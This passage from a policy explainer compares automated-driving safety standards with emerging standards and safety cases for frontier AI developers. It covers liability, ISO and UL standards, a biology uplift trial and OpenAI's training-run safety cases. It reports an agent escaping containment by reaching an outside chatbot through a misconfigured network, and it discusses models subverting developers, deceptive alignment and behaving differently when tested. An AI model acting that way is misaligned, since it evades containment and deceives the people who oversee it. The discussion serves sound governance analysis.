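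The best argument for relying on investors is that securities law punishes false claims about safety even where no safety law applies. A developer might break no rule by running a poorly contained test, but could still be sued if it had told shareholders that its containment was sound. GM paid $300 million to settle an earlier suit over statements about the safety and quality of its cars, according to *New York State Teachers' Retirement System v. General Motors Company*, a page by the investors' lawyers, BLB&G. By comparison, SB 53 caps the penalty for a false statement about catastrophic risk at $1 million per violation.

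However, such suits depend on shareholders losing money. Buyers who sue over a false prospectus can recover no more than the fall from the offer price, so while Anthropic's shares trade above $83, those who still hold them have nothing to claim, even if a statement turns out to be badly misleading. If the price later collapsed, the company would pay damages to shareholders from money that injured outsiders might also need.

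Securities law, like negligence law, gives companies a reason to make fewer specific safety promises. It also gives them a reason to issue general warnings. Anthropic told buyers that its technology might threaten humanity, so it has a strong defence against any buyer who later complains that the technology was dangerous. People who never bought a share have no claim under securities law, whatever the prospectus disclosed.

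## Standards for automated driving and standards for AI developers

Judges, insurers and investors often compare a company's practices with *technical standards* to decide whether it was careful. These are published documents, usually voluntary and written by committees of specialists, that describe how to design, test or manage something. Developers and regulators already use several for automated driving. The main AI standards cover how a company organises its work, but none of them explains how to show that a frontier model is safe enough.

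### How a voluntary standard gains force

Contracts are the most common way to make companies follow a standard. A carmaker that buys a braking computer usually requires the supplier to develop it under ISO 26262, the main standard for vehicle electronics, so a supplier that ignores the standard loses the business. Insurers can also require compliance, as AIUC does by making its own standard for AI agents a condition of cover. Courts can treat a standard as evidence of what reasonable care required.

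Laws can also cite standards, and the legal effect varies widely. NHTSA's vehicle rules make some private test methods compulsory by referring to them. European law often presumes that a company has complied if it followed the relevant standard. Texas's 2025 AI law sometimes gives a company a defence if it found a violation through its own review while substantially following recognised guidance. California requires large frontier developers only to describe how they use standards.

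### Broken parts and flawed designs

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 26262 in 2011 and revised it in 2018. ISO 26262 adapts an older, general standard for safety-related electronics to vehicles. It covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software.

Engineers list the ways a function could fail and rate each resulting hazard for severity (S, from 1 to 3), for how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter (E, from 1 to 4), and for how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm (C, from 1 to 3). The ratings determine how rigorous the design and testing must be, on a scale from A to D. The standard uses a lookup table, but it amounts to adding the numbers:

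S + E + C = 7 → A, 8 → B, 9 → C, 10 → D

Hazards with lower totals need only ordinary quality control. A loss of braking in town might score 3 + 4 + 3, which is a D. At that level, random hardware faults should make the safety function fail less than once in 100 million hours. If a driver could easily compensate for the loss of braking, C would fall to 1 and the hazard would drop to a B. A driverless car has no driver to do so, so its developer can seldom claim that reduction.

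A car can also be dangerous when nothing in it is broken. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe had working sensors, and its software ran as programmed, including a one-second delay before emergency braking. ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers this kind of hazard. ISO published a preliminary version in 2019, aimed mainly at driver assistance, and a full standard for all levels of automation in 2022.

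Under ISO 21448, developers look for *triggering conditions*, meaning circumstances that expose a weakness in the design, such as a person pushing a bicycle across a road where there is no pedestrian crossing. They can then redesign the system or restrict where it drives. They also have to use simulation and road tests to search for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of. Nobody can count the situations still undiscovered, so the developer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

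### UL 4600 and the newer driving standards

In April 2020, Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety organisation, published UL 4600, a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. The organisation revised the standard in 2022 and 2023.

UL 4600 lists what a developer's safety case must address, including perception, machine learning, maintenance, foreseeable misuse and people outside the vehicle. Some items are compulsory for any company that claims to follow the standard, and a company can omit others only if it explains why they don't apply. The company must also choose *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case is still true once the vehicle is in service.

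Someone independent of the development team must assess the case, though they can work for the same company. The standard sets no maximum crash rate, minimum mileage or required sensor. A developer can therefore use new technology without waiting for a committee to approve it. But the developer also proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, and a weak assessor might accept one that is too lenient.

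In 2025 ISO published ISO/TS 5083, on the design and testing of Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It grew out of a 2019 paper by eleven companies, including BMW, Baidu and Intel. A technical specification (TS) needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard and comes up for review within three years.

None of this fully solves the problem of neural networks in cars. Ullrich and colleagues found in November 2024 that existing methods could not handle the challenges inherent in AI, and that automotive standards lagged behind general AI standards in recognising how much a system's behaviour depends on data. ISO published its first specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024.

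Regulators use these standards but don't always make them compulsory. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires assessors of a maker's safety analysis to be competent in ISO 26262 and the preliminary version of ISO 21448. A maker may use another method, but assessors competent in those two standards will still judge it. In the United States, NHTSA discussed both standards and UL 4600 in 2020 as possible foundations for federal rules. In January 2025 it proposed a voluntary national programme in which independent assessors would review a company's safety case. California's DMV now requires safety cases and wrote its own list of topics for them to cover.

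### What the AI standards cover

The main AI documents are newer, and most concern organisations:

| Document | Publisher and date | Subject | What a company can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), December 2023 | A system for managing AI work | A certificate for the organisation |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | ISO and IEC, February 2023 | Managing risks from AI | Guidance only |
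| AI Risk Management Framework | US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), January 2023 | Governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk | Guidance only |
| Technical reports and briefs | Frontier Model Forum, from 2024 | Evaluations, risk thresholds and safeguards for frontier models | Guidance only |

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks whether a company has an AI policy, gives people clear responsibilities, assesses the effects of its systems and corrects its mistakes. The company has to justify leaving out any of the standard's 38 controls, and it chooses which of its activities the certificate will cover. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The certificate is evidence that the company has a process and follows it, but the auditor does not determine whether a particular model can help someone make a weapon, so a well-run company with a valid certificate could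 still release a dangerous model.

In Europe, a carmaker can be barred from selling cars if it loses its safety-management certificate, whereas an AI developer that lost its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would mainly lose customers who had asked for certification.

ISO/IEC 23894 applies ISO's general advice on risk management to AI. NIST's framework takes a similar approach, and in July 2024 NIST added a supplement on generative AI that covers subjects such as AI help with biological weapons. Both recommend that companies measure their risks, but neither specifies a test or a result that would be too dangerous.

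The Frontier Model Forum is more directly relevant. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It publishes advice on testing for dangerous capabilities, setting thresholds and using outside assessors. The developers that would have to follow this advice also control the Forum.

AI developers also have an informal norm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies. The shared elements include conditions for halting development, evaluations that try to bring out a model's full abilities, and some form of internal and external oversight. But the policies differ in detail, and the companies can rewrite them, as four leading developers have done with their promises to pause.

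### Europe's missing standard

Under the EU AI Act, a *harmonised standard* is a European standard made at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's official journal, a company that complies with it has a *presumption of conformity*, which means regulators must assume that the company meets the legal duties the standard covers unless they have evidence to the contrary.

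In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI systems. Their joint committee, JTC 21, missed its April 2025 deadline. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted faster procedures, hoping to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. The Commission gave the missing standards as a reason for proposing to delay the high-risk rules.

ISO/IEC 42001 is designed to help an organisation meet its own objectives, whereas the AI Act protects the health, safety and rights of other people. JTC 21 therefore had to write a separate standard for quality management rather than adopt ISO/IEC 42001.

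The 2023 request also predates the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and no harmonised standard covers frontier developers' duties yet. Article 55 lets a developer rely on the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published", but the code does not bring the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. The Commission therefore has somewhat more freedom to disagree with a developer that has signed the code than with one that follows a harmonised standard. If suitable standards are not produced, the Act lets the Commission write its own specifications, which carry the same presumption.

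The delay has a benefit. If a committee had set tests for frontier models in 2023, it would have written them for chatbots, before agents could break into other companies' servers. The code is easier to revise than a European standard, and it already requires signatories to assess loss of control and cyberattacks.

### California's standards clause

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe in their published frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. FPF's *California's SB 53*, an explainer from a privacy think tank, lists this among the frameworks' required contents. The act doesn't name a standard or require a company to adopt one.

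The clause can still create a legal duty, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. A company that promised to test every model under a named standard and then skipped a test could face a fine, so vague wording is legally safer for the company.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to comply with SB 53, states that the company's approach to safety is "informed by" ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework, a commitment that would be hard to violate. The document is more specific about protecting data and model weights. OpenAI describes its security programme as aligned with ISO 27001, the main information security standard, and with three related standards, and adds that it undergoes a recognised kind of outside audit. OpenAI could be more specific here because information security had mature standards long before frontier AI existed.

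In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, concedes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks. Lehane wants developers to agree on standards now, starting with how they monitor their models, and wants Congress to add compulsory ones. Developers could agree quickly, but companies that write their own standard will be tempted to choose requirements they already meet.

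### A claim about pedestrians and a claim about biology

A safety case for a robotaxi and one for an AI model can have the same structure. The table sets out a simplified claim of the kind UL 4600 calls for beside one that a frontier developer might make:

| Part of the argument | Robotaxi | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The car poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians | The model gives novices no significant help in making a known biological weapon |
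| Conditions | Mapped city streets, up to 30 mph, no heavy snow | People with basic technical training, compared with what they could do without the model |
| Supporting claim | The car detects every kind of pedestrian in time to stop | Novices who use the model do no better at difficult laboratory work |
| Evidence | Recorded encounters, simulations and track tests | A randomised laboratory trial, written tests and attempts by experts to obtain help |
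| Sign that the claim has failed | Late detections in service | Better results with a newer model |

"In time to stop" can be turned into a distance. If v is the car's speed, t is the time it takes to react and a is its deceleration, the car needs:

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

At 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 22 metres to stop. The developer can then test whether the car recognises children, wheelchair users and people carrying large objects from at least that far away.

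Suppose the developer tests 3,000 encounters without a late detection. By the formula used earlier for crash-free miles, it can be 95% confident that the true rate of late detections is below one in 1,000. If the fleet meets 100,000 pedestrians a day, that could still mean 100 late detections daily, though most of those people would not be in the car's path. The result applies only to encounters like the ones in the test, which may not include someone pushing a bicycle or someone lying underneath the car, as the pedestrian in San Francisco was after the Cruise car had stopped. The developer would need a separate claim about what the car does after a collision.

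The best evidence on the biology claim is a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned participants to work with AI models or with the internet alone. The participants attempted tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic code. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

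That difference is not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the models gave no help. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares that finished in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly:

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

The margin of error here is about 7.5 percentage points, so AI could have lowered the completion rate by nine points or raised it by six, which would almost double it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as they had. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. On the cell-growing task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI. The researchers concluded that the models gave a modest benefit but did not substantially increase completion.

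The comparison group used by Hong and colleagues also doesn't quite match OpenAI's criterion. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the second of three risk tiers if it gives novices meaningful help relative to the tools available in 2021, but Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet of 2025. Their tasks were also a stand-in for weapon-making, which no ethical trial could include, and the volunteers didn't have a terrorist's motives or years to practise.

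The age of the models is a bigger gap, because the trial ran from June to August 2025 and is weak evidence about models released in late 2026. OpenAI treats a single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, since better tools and prompting may later bring out more. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) links to its report that OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biological and chemical risk, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help. OpenAI therefore no longer relies on the claim in the table for its best model. It has to argue instead that its safeguards stop dangerous requests, which requires different evidence, such as repeated attempts by skilled people to get around them.

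Better driving software makes the claim about pedestrians easier to support, while a better general-purpose model makes the claim about biology harder to support. Engineers can also update the evidence for the car overnight by running new software through thousands of recorded encounters. Testing the biology claim in a laboratory trial with human volunteers takes months, and the developers may have replaced the models by the time the results appear.

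A developer could partly solve this by using the trial to check whether cheaper written biology tests predict how volunteers perform in the laboratory. If they did, the developer could give those tests to each new model. Hong and colleagues' results are discouraging, since models that scored well on written tests made little difference to volunteers' performance in the laboratory.

### OpenAI's safety cases

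OpenAI took up the proposal in *Safety cases for frontier AI* for its training runs two years later. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September 2026, argues that a developer should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because the complexity of new models makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. By November, safety cases were part of OpenAI's process for managing frontier models.

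The case for a training run has to cover how OpenAI trains the model to behave as intended, contains it and monitors it. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* reports that a colleague from outside the team writes a dissent report, which looks for weaknesses in the argument and estimates the risk separately, and that the team has to respond. The case then goes to the head of research or a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI is supposed to be ready to pause every affected run.

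Other reviewers become involved as a model approaches release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee, may check decisions at each stage. The advisory group consists of OpenAI's own leaders, and under the company's *Preparedness Framework* it makes recommendations that OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject.

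The containment failure of 20 September shows how such a case could be tested. An agent working on a search task used a badly configured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the work only after two and a half hours. A claim that the model could not reach the internet would have been false. A claim that monitors would detect the failure would have held up fairly well, but a claim that staff could stop the model promptly would not. OpenAI has since added barriers and its 35-second halt system.

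The process seems to have some effect. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI held back models including GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But everyone with a veto over a training run is an OpenAI executive, with colleagues who want to finish the run. The reviewers must judge a risk that would fall partly on the public, using a case the public cannot read.

On 16 November the company brought in four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for their access, conflicts of interest and publication. The most informative test of a safety case may be Apollo's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that a team of six will spend four months examining four claims:

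- Training did not reward a model for subverting its developer.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Each part of OpenAI's argument could fail separately, so Apollo's findings could show OpenAI which part needs work. OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be left out of the published reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

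Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive, and Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of assessors. An assessor under UL 4600 judges whether the whole safety case meets the standard, while OpenAI's four assessors examine agreed parts of its work and have no outside standard to apply.

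Internal criticism also depends on employees feeling safe to disagree. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn, including Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its safety-case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They are parties to the dispute, so their account is not neutral. But if they are right about the fear, a dissent report may look thorough while omitting the objection most likely to stop a run.

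### Whether frontier AI is ready for standards

Driving standards built on decades of safety engineering. In the 1940s, American military engineers were listing the ways equipment could fail and the effects of each failure. In the early 1960s, engineers at Bell Labs developed fault trees, which trace an accident back to combinations of causes. By the time ISO published its standard for vehicle electronics in 2011, engineers broadly agreed on how to look for hazards and what counted as a malfunction.

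Frontier AI has no comparable agreement. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the field lacked a rigorous science of evaluation. Developers also change their methods quickly. OpenAI published its current Preparedness Framework in April 2025. By August 2026, it considered its safety rules outdated and was rewriting them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). ISO usually takes about three years to write a standard, so a detailed test for frontier models could be obsolete before the committee voted on it.

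UL 4600 is good evidence against this objection because it was useful even though the technology was changing rapidly. It came out six months before Waymo opened its fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix, when nobody knew how safe such vehicles would be or which designs would succeed. The standard therefore set no numerical safety thresholds. It required developers to argue that their vehicles were safe, have someone independent check the argument, and keep measuring whether it still held. UL revised the standard twice in three years.

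A similar standard for AI could require every safety case to cover misuse by novices, theft of the weights, escape from a test environment and monitoring failures. It could also require a new case after each major training run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* suggests that the method can transfer. It treats a model's weapons-related capabilities and *deceptive alignment* as hazardous events and sketches a safety argument about each. In deceptive alignment, a model only appears to share its developer's goals.

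UL 4600 could assume that a car would not change its behaviour to pass a test. In its guidelines, OpenAI tells staff to track whether a model has recognised that it is being tested and changed its behaviour, because good results from such a model may not predict what it does in use. An AI standard would therefore have to require evidence that the tests can be trusted, and researchers don't yet have a reliable way to provide it.

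Leaving out a pass mark is also riskier in a standard for AI developers than in one for automated driving. If a robotaxi company sets its own risk limit too high, crashes will soon reveal the mistake, and a regulator can take the cars off the road. A developer that sets its limit too high for biological weapons risk may get no such warning. For risks like that, someone other than the developer would have to decide how much evidence is enough.

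Who writes the standard would matter too. Insurers and government officials worked on UL 4600 alongside developers, whereas the Frontier Model Forum's members are all companies that sell models or AI services. California's new laws on AI auditors and on organisations that verify models could help create a profession able to assess safety cases. Those assessors will need a common list of what to look for, and they would have good reason to help write it.
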